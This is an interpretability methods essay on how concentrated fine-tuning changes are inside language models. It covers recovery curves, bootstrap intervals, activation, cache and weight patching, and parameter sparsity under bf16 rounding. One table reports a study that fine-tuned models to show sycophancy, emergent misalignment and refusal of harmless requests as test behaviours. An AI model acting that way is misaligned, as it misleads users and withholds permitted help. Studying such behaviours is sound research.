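Idle heads raise the Gini coefficient to almost 1 but don't change any of the counts. The thin tail then multiplies k95 by 63 and more than doubles the entropy count, but raises the participation ratio by less than a quarter. Taking absolute values of noisy estimates can produce a tail like this even when there is no real one.

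The six criteria don't determine whether P or Q is more concentrated. The Hoyer measure, a rescaled version of the participation ratio, also meets all six when the number of components is fixed. P is clearly more concentrated on the Hoyer measure (0.628 against 0.575), but Q is slightly more concentrated on the Gini coefficient. The criteria leave the order open because P's curve is higher at the start and Q's is higher from the third component on. If one curve were at least as high as the other everywhere, the Gini coefficient, the participation ratio and the entropy count would all rank P and Q the same way.

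### Models of different sizes and units of different sizes

Suppose a behavioral difference needs 20 of 1,000 heads in a small model and 40 of 4,000 in a larger one. The difference is more spread out in the larger model by count, but more concentrated there by share (1% against 2%). The count matters to someone who has to inspect or repair the components, while the share is a better measure of how much of the network is involved. Gemma's lower share in the safety-neuron study is one reason to report both.

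Finer units inflate the counts. If a researcher cuts every component of P and Q into two equal halves, k90 becomes 10 and 6, both effective numbers double, and the Gini coefficients don't change. Cutting only some components is worse because it can change which curve ranks as more concentrated. For example, splitting only P's top component into two shares of 25 raises P's participation ratio from 3.26 to 5.49, which moves P from more concentrated than Q to much less concentrated.

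Studies often divide a network into parts of unequal size. The 17-head study used both attention heads and MLP slices, with eight slices per layer. The network's structure doesn't require eight, and if the slices had been half as large, one that mattered might have counted as two. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces*, most of the apparent concentration came from some subspaces having more dimensions than others. Dividing each effect by its subspace's number of dimensions lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.46 to 0.22 in one case and from 0.33 to 0.05 in another.

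Leinster and Cobbold's remedy is a measure that accounts for how similar species are. In their example, biologists reclassify a species that makes up 60% of a community as two species of 30% each. The reciprocal of the largest share then rises from 1.67 to 3.33. If the two new species are treated as 90% similar, the effective numbers change only slightly. A researcher could use the same formula for network components, but would first have to decide what makes two neurons similar, and that choice could affect the result as much as the size of the units.

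### How certain k90 is

The prompts are a sample, so k90 has a margin of error. The usual way to estimate it is the bootstrap, which treats the prompts at hand as a stand-in for all the prompts that might have been used:

1. Draw as many prompts as the scoring set contains, with replacement. Some come up several times and about 37% not at all.
2. At each k, divide the total gain on the drawn prompts by their total gap.
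3. Read off k90.
4. Repeat this many times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

Zhang and Wang used 1,000 resamples for their intervals. They also used a paired bootstrap, which scores both things being compared on the same resampled prompts, so an unusually hard sample affects both. The same approach suits comparing k90 between two fine-tuned models.

The interval is often lopsided. If P's curve moved up or down by 3 points from one resample to the next, k90 would range from its original value of 5 up to 7. Some resamples may not reach 90% at any k tested. They belong in the interval as "more than the largest k tested", because dropping them would make the difference look more local than it is.

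Keeping the ranking fixed across resamples measures how well one particular list of components performs. To measure how much the whole procedure varies, the researcher has to redo the ranking in each resample, drawing the ranking prompts and the scoring prompts separately. Resampling all the prompts together and then splitting them would put copies of the same prompt in both sets.

Repeating the search on resampled data can change the list a lot. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for the connections responsible for three simple language tasks, each time within a single model (GPT-2 small or one of two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). They repeated each search on 100 resampled datasets and compared the resulting sets of connections using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two sets share divided by the number that appear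 in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561, which for two sets of 100 connections means about 72 in common. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 0.8, or about 89 in common, to call a result stable.

Part of the reason is that effects vary between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often close to half its mean, and for gradient estimates of the effect, it often exceeded the mean. Small changes in score then change which connections are selected.

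The number of components needed to reach a threshold can be stable across resamples even when the set of components is not. Reaching 95% in P takes the top five components and any three of the five that contribute 2% each. Two resamples might pick sets with only one of those small components in common. Both would give a k95 of 8, but the Jaccard index of the two sets would be 6/10. An interval for k90 covers only how many components suffice, so it should come with some measure of overlap to help judge whether it makes sense to name them.

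### Templates and training runs

Resampling prompts captures only the variation present in those prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, generated 1,000 prompts for the same task from different sentence templates and found the important connections for each prompt separately. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups that shared almost no important connections. An interval based on one template could therefore be narrow and still miss the k90 of another. It is safer to draw whole templates with replacement, and then prompts within each.

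Méloux and colleagues found much less sensitivity to wording. Their overlap was 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts, higher than for plain resampling. But they averaged over whole datasets before selecting connections and didn't paraphrase the agreement task, whereas Wu and colleagues compared single prompts. I wouldn't assume from either result that wording is harmless in a comparison of two models.

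Training runs are another source of variation. A bootstrap over prompts keeps both models fixed, so it only supports claims about that pair. A claim about what DPO does to a model needs several fine-tuned copies, trained with different random seeds (which determine, for example, the order of the training examples). Suppose five runs give k90 values of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 31, and a prompt bootstrap for the first run gives an interval of 11 to 14. The interval may be sound for that run, but it doesn't account for the variation between runs, one of which gave 31.

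To include variation from both runs and prompts, one can draw runs with replacement and then draw prompts with replacement within each drawn run. This works poorly with very few runs. Three runs allow only ten different resamples of the runs, and none can include a run more extreme than those already observed. With so few runs, it is more honest to list the k90 of each one.

### What to report

Researchers should publish the whole curve, as both a table and a plot, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. The curve should have an uncertainty band, and its size axis should be logarithmic if the interesting part lies below a few percent of the components. Reporting k50, k90 and k95 as well shows whether a verdict depends on the threshold. For P, an entry might read "k50 = 1, k90 = 5 (95% interval 5–7), k95 = 8, out of 10 components". If the effects roughly add, it also helps to report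 an effective number, preferably at both q = 1 and q = 2.

Researchers should choose the thresholds before they see the curve, and state what the percentages refer to. If a curve levels off at 85% of the gap, k90 doesn't exist. Some might instead report the point where the curve reaches 90% of its plateau, which would be 76.5% of the gap. That can be a sensible number to report, but it needs a different name from k90.

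## Layers and token positions

Attention heads and neurons have no natural order, so a researcher has to rank them before drawing a recovery curve. Layers and token positions do have an order, which makes their patches harder to interpret. Each layer takes the output of earlier layers as input, and each position can attend to earlier positions. Activations copied from one layer or position therefore also carry results that the source network computed at earlier ones.

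### What a patch at one layer carries

Because the residual stream is a running sum, replacing all of the recipient's stream with the source's after layer 8, at every token position, transfers the contributions of the source's first eight layers. The recipient then computes exactly what a network with those eight layers and the recipient's remaining layers would compute. Building such a network is called model stitching.

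A curve of these patches is therefore cumulative, so its height at layer 8 reflects layers 1 to 8 together. After the last layer, the recipient only converts the stream into logits, so recovery must be close to 100% if both models do this the same way. Only the change from layer 7 to layer 8 measures what layer 8's new weights do when they follow the source's earlier layers. Those weights might have a different effect after the recipient's earlier layers, which is why Zhou crosses the early and late layers of two models.

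A narrower patch replaces only what layer 8 adds to the residual stream, but that addition still depends on the source model's earlier layers. Copying layer 8's weights into the target model instead removes this dependence.

Suppose training changes only layer 2 of a six-layer network. Layer 2 now writes a signal at a word in the middle of the prompt, and an unchanged attention head in layer 4 copies the signal to the last position, where it determines the answer. Patching from the trained network into the original gives:

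| What the researcher copies | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole stream, all positions | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Whole stream, last position only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only what the layer adds, all positions | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The layer's weights | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

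Only the weight patch singles out layer 2. Patching the last position makes it look as if training changed layer 4, although it did not.

*Represented but misread* found a similar split in real models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Supervised fine-tuning made their answers less accurate. In the two models with published checkpoints for each training stage, stitching traced the change to the early layers. But from the middle of the network onward, copying activations transferred the change only when done at positions after the text. A study that patched only those positions in the later layers would have missed the early changes.

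On the capital-letters task, Sun and colleagues found that activation patching ranked middle-layer heads highest, while weight patching favored neurons in early layers. To see whether the early neurons feed those heads, they traced the top 20 heads back to the neurons whose changed weights should most affect the heads' inputs. In three Llama models, these neurons overlapped with the weight-patching neurons by 34–37%, averaged over six tasks. This is consistent with the early neurons feeding the heads, but both lists depend on the same weight changes, so some overlap might appear anyway.

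### Is preference alignment in one layer?

*Alignment is Localized* argues that training on human preferences acts through a narrow set of middle layers. It compares Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of responses, each with one response that human judges preferred and one they rejected. Each pair's score is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Copying the Instruct model's hidden states into the base model, one layer at a time, raised this score most in the middle layers. Random noise and the base model's own states had almost no effect.

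A peak in the middle layers doesn't show that training changed those layers, because the copied states also depend on all the layers before them. The small effect of patching late layers is also odd. If the patches covered every position, patching the last layer should have recovered nearly the whole gap. Perhaps they covered only some positions, or perhaps the middle-layer patches pushed the score far beyond the gap. It is hard to tell which, because the paper reports changes in log-probability instead of shares of the gap.

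The effect is large enough to make overshoot plausible. At layer 9 the mean effect is about 160, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response by roughly 10^69. Scoring the two responses separately would show whether the patch made the preferred response more likely or only made the rejected one less likely.

Patching in the other direction, from base to Instruct, had minimal effect. The paper takes this as evidence that alignment information flows one way, but the result fits better with a preference that later layers can rebuild. If the preference had to pass through a bottleneck at layer 8, replacing the states there with the base model's should have removed it.

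The second line of evidence is a LASSO regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. For each response pair, the regression predicts the effect of patching from 16 distances between the two models' hidden states, one per layer. Layer 8 received a coefficient of −0.18, and every other layer received zero.

LASSO's selection of a single layer is weak evidence that only that layer matters, because LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest. Neighboring layers are likely to be strongly correlated, since the residual stream after layer 8 is the stream after layer 7 plus layer 8's output. Suppose the distances at layers 7 and 8 have correlations of −0.30 and −0.31 with the patching effect and 0.98 with each other. LASSO then keeps layer 8 and sets layer 7 to zero at almost any penalty that keeps either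 of them, although the two predict the effect almost equally well. With another sample of 80 pairs, it could easily keep layer 7 instead. Repeating the regression on resampled pairs would show how often LASSO keeps layer 8.

The negative coefficient is also a problem, because it means that patching helped less on pairs where the two models differed more at layer 8. The regression can only explain why patching helps more on some pairs than on others, so a layer that contributed the same large amount on every pair would get a coefficient of zero.

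The third test checks whether the change is low-rank, meaning confined to a few directions. The paper used singular value decomposition, which splits a set of activations into components ordered by how much of the variation they account for. It copied only the top four components of the Instruct model's layer 9 activations into the base model. The mean effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for copying the full activations.

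The paper decomposed the Instruct model's activations, not the difference between the two models' activations, so much of what the top components capture could be the same in both models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* decomposed the difference, which is the right choice for this question. A useful control would be to reduce the base model's own activations to four components and put them back into the base model. If the score also rose by about 160, alignment would not explain the effect.

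It is also unclear how much of the variance the four components capture. The figure is about 15% in the text, but the table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. If the components retain 98.6% of the variance, the patch copied nearly everything, so the matching effect is unsurprising. If they retain 15%, the patch discarded most of the activations' variation and still scored slightly higher than the full transplant, which suggests that the score may reflect disruption.

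The data do indicate that, for this pair of models, the Instruct model's middle-layer states contain something that shifts the base model's score toward the preferred responses, and that noise doesn't have the same effect. The shift may not come from preference training alone, because the two models also differ in everything else that instruction tuning changed. It is still unknown which layers training changed, and along how many directions.

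### Using different weights at different positions

The same difficulty arises with token positions. Replacing the stream at the last token overwrites what that position has gathered from earlier tokens, so a researcher can't tell whether the model retrieves a fact there or carries it over from an earlier token. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* by switching weights instead of activations. Their hybrid model uses the fine-tuned weights to process some tokens and the original weights for the others.

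They fine-tuned four models, including Gemma and Llama 3, on invented facts about which actors had appeared in a film together. The hybrid then completed a sentence that named one of the actors, and was scored as correct if the right name was among its five most probable next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those positions left accuracy near zero.

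For some models and sentences, either the name or the last token alone was enough, so a test that removed the new weights from only one of these positions could miss that position's contribution. When Nief and colleagues trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about real films, each position alone gave weaker results, but the two together still recovered nearly everything.

### Handing over the KV cache

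When a language model writes an answer, each new token attends to earlier ones through their keys and values, which the model stores in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier positions affect later ones only through this cache. Swapping the cache between two models therefore tests whether a fine-tuned behavior comes from how the model processes the prompt or from what its weights do while it writes.

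Loos and Eberle used LoRA to teach three models 12 behaviors each, then swapped caches in both directions. The results depended on the kind of behavior:

| Behavior | Does the fine-tuned cache produce it in the base model? | Does the fine-tuned model lose it with the base cache? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, writing in lowercase | mostly | mostly |
| Emergent misalignment, sycophancy | mostly | mostly |
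| Reasoning step by step despite instructions not to (Qwen models) | yes | yes |
| The same (Llama) | yes | no |
| Extracting records, parsing commands, transcribing pronunciation | mostly no | mostly no |

The first two groups are style conventions and dispositions, and the last is skills. The base model can already write German when asked, so an altered prompt cache may only have to trigger that ability. The base model has never seen the codes and labels needed for the record-extraction and parsing tasks, and the fine-tuned cache didn't help it on those tasks.

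To find the positions responsible, Loos and Eberle handed over the cache one token at a time. The recipient read the first k positions from the source's cache and computed the rest itself. They then compared its predictions for the tokens of a fixed answer with those of both unpatched models:

proximity = distance from base / (distance from base + distance from fine-tuned)

The distances are average KL divergences. A proximity of 0 means the hybrid's predictions match the base model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's. A hybrid at a distance of 0.6 from the base model and 0.2 from the fine-tuned model has a proximity of 0.75, but so does a hybrid at distances of 6 and 2, which resembles neither model. A rise in proximity therefore doesn't guarantee that the hybrid has moved closer to the fine-tuned model, and proximity is not a recovery fraction.

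In Qwen3.5-4B, almost all of the shift for conventions and dispositions occurred at the last template tokens, the nine fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer. When the base model received the fine-tuned cache for everything up to the end of the user's message, proximity was only 0.02–0.17. When the fine-tuned model instead received the base model's cache for the same span, proximity was 0.98–1.00.

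The pattern was less extreme in Qwen2.5-7B, which has a system prompt, a fixed instruction placed before the user's message. For lowercase, German, step-by-step reasoning and two of the three kinds of misalignment, proximity rose quickly within the system prompt. The user's message mostly added little, and the final template tokens added a further shift, which was largest for the dispositions. Loos and Eberle note that the decisive tokens are the same in every training example, and suggest that fine-tuning can "write" a behavior into positions that are present in every input.

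Several behaviors didn't follow this pattern. For the skills, predictions generally stayed closer to the base model's wherever the handover ended. Sycophancy kept increasing as the handover continued into the answer. In Qwen2.5, lowercase writing moved only partway, reaching about 48% of answers even with the fine-tuned cache.

The jump at the last template tokens has the same ambiguity as a peak at a layer. The source computes those tokens' keys and values after reading the whole prompt, so they can carry information from any earlier position. The low proximity just before them shows that the fine-tuned processing of the user's message isn't enough without them. To test whether the template tokens are enough on their own, a researcher would have to patch only those. Loos and Eberle cite a similar test of general chat training by Minder and colleagues, who recovered much of the chat model's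 output distribution by using its activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else.

Training settings also affect how much a behavior depends on the prompt cache. At the standard learning rate, the German-speaking Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it had to use the base model's prompt cache. At ten times that rate, it still gave 64% of its answers in German, and at twenty times, 86%. When Loos and Eberle trained all the weights at a high learning rate, the base model gave only 21% of its answers in German when using the fine-tuned model's prompt cache, although the fine-tuned model itself almost always answered in German. The same behavior can therefore depend on a few prompt positions after one training run and arise mostly while the model generates its answer after another.

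### Concentration in the text a model writes

A difference can also be concentrated in a few of the tokens a model writes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. It compared the predictions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions trained this way, at each token of the trained models' own solutions to competition math problems. The comparison used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence.

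The predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed predictions at many more positions. The sparsity is partly due to the text, since any competent model is nearly certain of many tokens in a solution. The positions where predictions barely changed were mostly ones where the models were already confident.

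The team also tested whether the few differing tokens affected accuracy. When the base model wrote the solution and the trained model supplied a small fraction of the tokens, accuracy rose toward the trained model's. When the trained model wrote the solution, a similarly small number of tokens from the base model lowered accuracy to the base level. Each swapped token affects everything written after it, so a few can change a whole solution. The result is weak evidence of how many components inside the network produce those tokens.

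In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to close a similar gap by steering the base model, or adding a chosen direction to its activations. Their "thinking models" are trained to reason at length before answering, some through reinforcement learning and others by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning (distillation).

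For each pair of models, they learned between 5 and 15 directions, each meant to trigger one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result. The base model then wrote the solution while the thinking model ran alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations determined which direction to add. Recovery is the share of the accuracy gap that steering closed on three sets of math problems:

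| Training of the thinking model | Size | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH | Tokens steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% | 5–7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 5–9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% | 6–7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% | about 12% |
| Distillation | 1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% | 12–16% |
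| Distillation | 8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% | 13–18% |
| Distillation | 14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% | 13–15% |
| Distillation | 32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% | 23–24% |
| Both | 32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 22–29% |

Venhoff and colleagues report that steering closed, on average, roughly 76% of the gap for reinforcement learning and 11% for distillation. The 11% matches the table only if the average includes the model trained with both methods; the four distilled models alone average 8.5%. The results behind the 76% vary widely. On the two harder problem sets, steering closed only about half to three fifths of the gap for the 7B and 32B models.

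The choice of tokens mattered in both models tested, but more in the smaller one. Steering at random positions instead of the selected ones cut average recovery on GSM8K and MATH500 from about 77% to −8% in the 1.5B model and to 28% in the 32B model. Replacing the learned directions with random ones of the same size made both models perform worse than they did without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. The high recovery is reasonable evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning, but the directions were trained to reproduce the thinking model's next tokens and may have added something the base model lacked. The claim about distillation is based on a failure to close the gap, and they acknowledge that better directions might close more of it. The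 share of tokens steered also understates how much the hybrid relies on the thinking model, which has to run at every token to determine where to steer the base model.

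## Counting the parameters that matter

A parameter is the smallest unit a researcher can move between models, so counting parameters measures how widely training spread a change more finely than counting layers or neurons does. A researcher can count the parameters that changed, those that are enough to give the original model the behavior when copied into it, or those that must be reset to remove the behavior from the trained model.

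Suppose training changes 600 of a network's 1,000 parameters, but only the changes to A and B affect the behavior:

| How A and B work | Changed | Enough to install | Enough to remove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either change produces the behavior | 600 | 1 | 2 |
| The behavior needs both changes | 600 | 2 | 1 |

The number of changed parameters is an upper limit on the other two counts, because copying or resetting all of them turns one model into the other. Copying a set of parameters into the original model produces the same hybrid as resetting all the others in the trained model. So if 1% of the parameters are enough to install a behavior, resetting the other 99% won't remove it.

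### Grafting with a learned mask

The second count goes back to Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. They then looked for the smallest set of fine-tuned parameters that would do the task when grafted onto the pre-trained model:

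grafted parameters = mask × fine-tuned parameters + (1 − mask) × pre-trained parameters

The mask has a 1 for each parameter to copy and a 0 for each one to leave alone. The goal is a mask with very few ones and a low error on the task. There are far too many masks to try, and gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is either on or off, so Panigrahi and colleagues let each entry take any value between 0 and 1:

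mask = start × (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − start) × σ(S)

The first guess at the mask, "start", selects the parameters that moved furthest during fine-tuning. Each parameter has its own number S, which the sigmoid function σ maps to a value between 0 and 1. Every σ(S) begins near 0, so the mask begins close to the first guess, and raising a parameter's S moves its mask entry toward the opposite value. The search takes 100 gradient steps on the task's error, adjusting only the S values and keeping the pre-trained and fine-tuned parameter values fixed.

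The grafted models used at most 0.01% of the parameters (fewer than 8,500) and kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy (F1 for two tasks) on all 12 tasks with larger training sets. With small training sets, three of the 13 tasks fell slightly short, at 93–94%. GPT-2 needed 0.05% of its parameters.

The 95% is a share of accuracy, not of the gap. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.7%, which is 96% of the original. If the pre-trained model started at 50%, about what guessing would get, the recovery fraction is (84.7 − 50) / (88.0 − 50) = 91%. If it started at 60%, the fraction is 88%.

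The grafted model also differs from the fine-tuned one in ways that accuracy doesn't show. They agreed on only 88.9% of the QNLI questions. Since there are only two possible answers, the fine-tuned model alone must have been right on about 7.2% of the questions, and the graft alone on about 3.9%. The graft was also much less overconfident. Its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the fine-tuned model. Panigrahi and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage, but it means that the 0.01% leaves out part of what fine-tuning did, which a score based on KL divergence would count as missing.

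Simply grafting the most-changed parameters worked much worse, especially for the smallest sets, although the optimized masks kept many of them.

### Does the mask find a skill or train one?

Optimizing a mask on task examples is a kind of training, even though it can only choose between two existing values for each parameter. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million parameters to copy takes about 125,000 bits, far more than recording several thousand yes-or-no training labels. So in principle, the search could assemble a new solution from changes that did something else in the fine-tuned model.

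The search found no good graft when it could copy only biases, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums. It also failed when the parameters outside the mask were set to zero instead of their pre-trained values, even with 90% of the network kept, and when the models were trained with a different optimizer. The failure with a different optimizer is the best evidence that the search depends on the particular changes fine-tuning made, since a search that could build the skill from almost any set of changes should have worked on those models too.

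Panigrahi and colleagues also trained only the parameters in the mask, starting from the pre-trained model. On QNLI this reached 87.4%, compared with 84.7% for the graft. This shows that those parameters can learn the task, but not that ordinary fine-tuning stored the skill in them. For example, training only the biases reached 87.8%, but grafting the biases of a normally fine-tuned model onto the pre-trained model works poorly.

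In models trained on several tasks at once, the masks for different tasks barely overlapped, though they overlapped more when the tasks were similar. This fits the idea that each skill is located in its own part of the network. It would also happen if the mask search were itself training the skills, because each search optimizes for a different task.

A more direct test would be to keep the size of every parameter's change, randomize its sign, and run the search again. If the resulting graft still did the task well, most of its performance would come from the choice of parameters in the mask. Without such a test, 0.01% is best read as the size of a sufficient set that an optimizer could find using labels. The fine-tuned model may not keep the skill in those parameters.

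### The optimizer can change the answer

The successful grafts came from models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). On the two tasks where Panigrahi and colleagues tried AdamW, a more common optimizer for language models, they found no sparse graft that performed well. They did find such grafts after adding an L1 penalty to fine-tuning, which increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of the absolute changes in the model's parameters.

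The likely reason is that the two optimizers set step sizes differently. SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. If one parameter's gradient is always 1 and another's is always 0.001, SGD moves the first parameter 1,000 times as far as the second, while AdamW moves both about equally. AdamW therefore makes many small changes that barely matter individually but may matter together. Under an L1 penalty, a parameter does not change unless moving it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

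So two models can learn the same task about equally well, yet the skill can appear local in only one of them. A count like 8,500 describes one model and its training, not the task. The search also failed to find a small sufficient set in the AdamW model, but one might still exist.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more probable. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counted how many parameters this changes. They compared released models before and after training with seven algorithms, including DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning. Training left 68.5% to 96.0% of the parameters unchanged, which they summarize as an update to 5–30% of the network. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged.

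The changes were sparse only by parameter count. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed parameters, except for the normalization layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full-rank (99.2–99.8% of the maximum), so together they could move a matrix's output in almost any direction, much like the change to the diagonal in the first section's table.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training the changed parameters alone could produce the behavior. They recorded which parameters had changed by the end of a full training run, then repeated the run from the start with all other parameters frozen. With DPO, the average test score was 41.9 for the restricted run and 40.3 for the full one. With PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate steps of reasoning, the scores were 72.2 and 69.8. Freezing the other parameters did not lower the scores, and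 the small gains may be noise.

They also report that the restricted and full runs ended with nearly the same parameters. At a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the parameters matched for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and at 0.0001 all of them did. The match at 0.0001 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the learning rate was only 0.0000005. An optimizer like AdamW moves a parameter by about that much per step, so a parameter would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001. The untrained model might match the trained one almost as well at that tolerance.

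Transplanting all the changed parameters reproduces the trained model by definition, so this experiment doesn't show how many are needed. A much smaller subset might be enough.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the sparsity of the updates depends mainly on whether the training text resembles what the model would already write. Reinforcement learning may therefore not be the cause. When they used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers, about 90% of the parameters stayed the same. When a model went through DPO without first being fine-tuned on similar data, only about 7% stayed the same.

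### How much of the sparsity is rounding?

Mukherjee and colleagues treated a parameter as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Their appendix also gives results for smaller tolerances, and for some models the difference is large:

| Model and algorithm | Changed, tolerance 0.00001 | Changed, tolerance 0.00000001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus-7B, KTO | 4.0% | 28.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO | 10.9% | 40.6% |
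| Math-Shepherd Mistral-7B, PPO | 19.2% | 47.6% |
| Tülu-3-8B, DPO | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GRPO | 31.5% | 31.9% |

All these models use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits. The gap between neighboring bf16 numbers grows with their size, from about 0.000008 near 0.001 to about 0.00012 near 0.02. Even the smallest possible change to a weight above about 0.002 exceeds the larger tolerance, so that tolerance only affects the count for smaller weights, where it ignores small changes.

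Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, call a fixed tolerance unreliable for this reason. They used a relative tolerance, which in effect checks whether the stored values are identical. By this measure, reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the parameters unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8%. The contrast remains, although the range for reinforcement learning now extends much lower.

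Comparing stored weights exactly doesn't reveal changes lost to rounding. To change a stored weight of 0.02, training has to move it by about 0.00006, half the distance to the next value that can be stored. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, that takes about 120 steps in the same direction. Many training programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where small steps can add up until they cross that threshold. Without a master copy, rounding erases each small step before the next one.

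Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, observed this directly in five models. At each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of the parameters had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. A lack of training signal is therefore probably not why most parameters look unchanged. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise explains the sparsity it observed as a nearly dense 32-bit update that becomes sparse in bf16.

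Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran the same training in bf16 and in 32-bit precision. The 32-bit models performed identically to the bf16 models, but their updates were not sparse at all. Zhu and colleagues found that raising the learning rate also removed most of the sparsity, as expected if rounding hides small steps.

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of rounding in a released model. It repeats the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B from the published recipe, keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights in two runs were identical to the starting model's, compared with 47.9% in the released model. Rounding changed the update's effect on the model's outputs, measured relative to the effect of a random change of the same size, by only 3%, so the small changes it erased contributed little.

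Shiromani also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B without a master copy of the weights, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. About 99% of the weights never changed at the lowest learning rate, 90–91% at ten times that rate, and 36–46% at a hundred times. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore look extremely sparse too. Reinforcement learning usually uses lower learning rates, which probably explains some of the difference in sparsity between the two methods.

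Zhu and colleagues argue that precision can't be the whole explanation, because the training program they studied keeps its optimizer's running totals in 32-bit precision. They think reinforcement learning also tends to change particular regions of a network. In five models trained from the same starting point on different data, the visible changes in one layer overlapped with a Jaccard index of about 0.58, compared with 0.37–0.47 for random placement.

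However, rounding could also produce this overlap. Small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily, and all five models started with the same small weights. A fairer baseline would place the random changes mostly on small weights. Zhu and colleagues also found that the overlap disappeared when they rotated the network's weights without changing what it computes, but the rotation also changes which weights are small. Rounding accounts for much of the apparent sparsity, and it is still unclear how much regional preference remains after controlling for weight size.

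### Weight Patching

In Weight Patching, Sun and colleagues transplant heads and neurons, which are larger than single parameters but smaller than whole layers. For a neuron, they copy the gate and up weights, which read from the residual stream, and the down weights, which write back to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 parameters, more than the entire RoBERTa graft. For a head, they copy the query and output weights, which total about 1.05 million parameters, as many as in 85 neurons. A given number of heads therefore makes up far more of the network than the same number of neurons.

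They tested six instructions, such as writing without commas. Instead of scoring whole answers, they scored an internal state, which they call the anchor. They ran the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at one position. They then chose the layer at which adding this direction to the base model best restored the behavior. The score is how similar a model's residual stream at that point is to the direction:

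effect = average over prompts of (hybrid's similarity − base's similarity) / (tuned model's similarity − base's similarity)

This avoids generating text, but it has drawbacks. Components after the anchor layer can't affect the score, so Sun and colleagues score those by KL divergence. The formula also divides by the gap separately for each prompt, which can make the score unstable when some gaps are tiny. And the six instructions are the ones for which the anchor worked well; the directions for the benchmark's other instructions were too weak to use.

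To avoid patching every neuron, they estimate the effects from gradients:

estimate = average over prompts of [sum over the component's parameters of (change in parameter × slope of similarity)] / gap in similarity

If the changes in a neuron's parameters, each multiplied by its slope, add up to 0.01 and the gap is 0.4, the estimated effect is 2.5%. This took about five seconds for all the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5.6 days of exact patching. The estimated and exact rankings agreed only in part:

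| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% |
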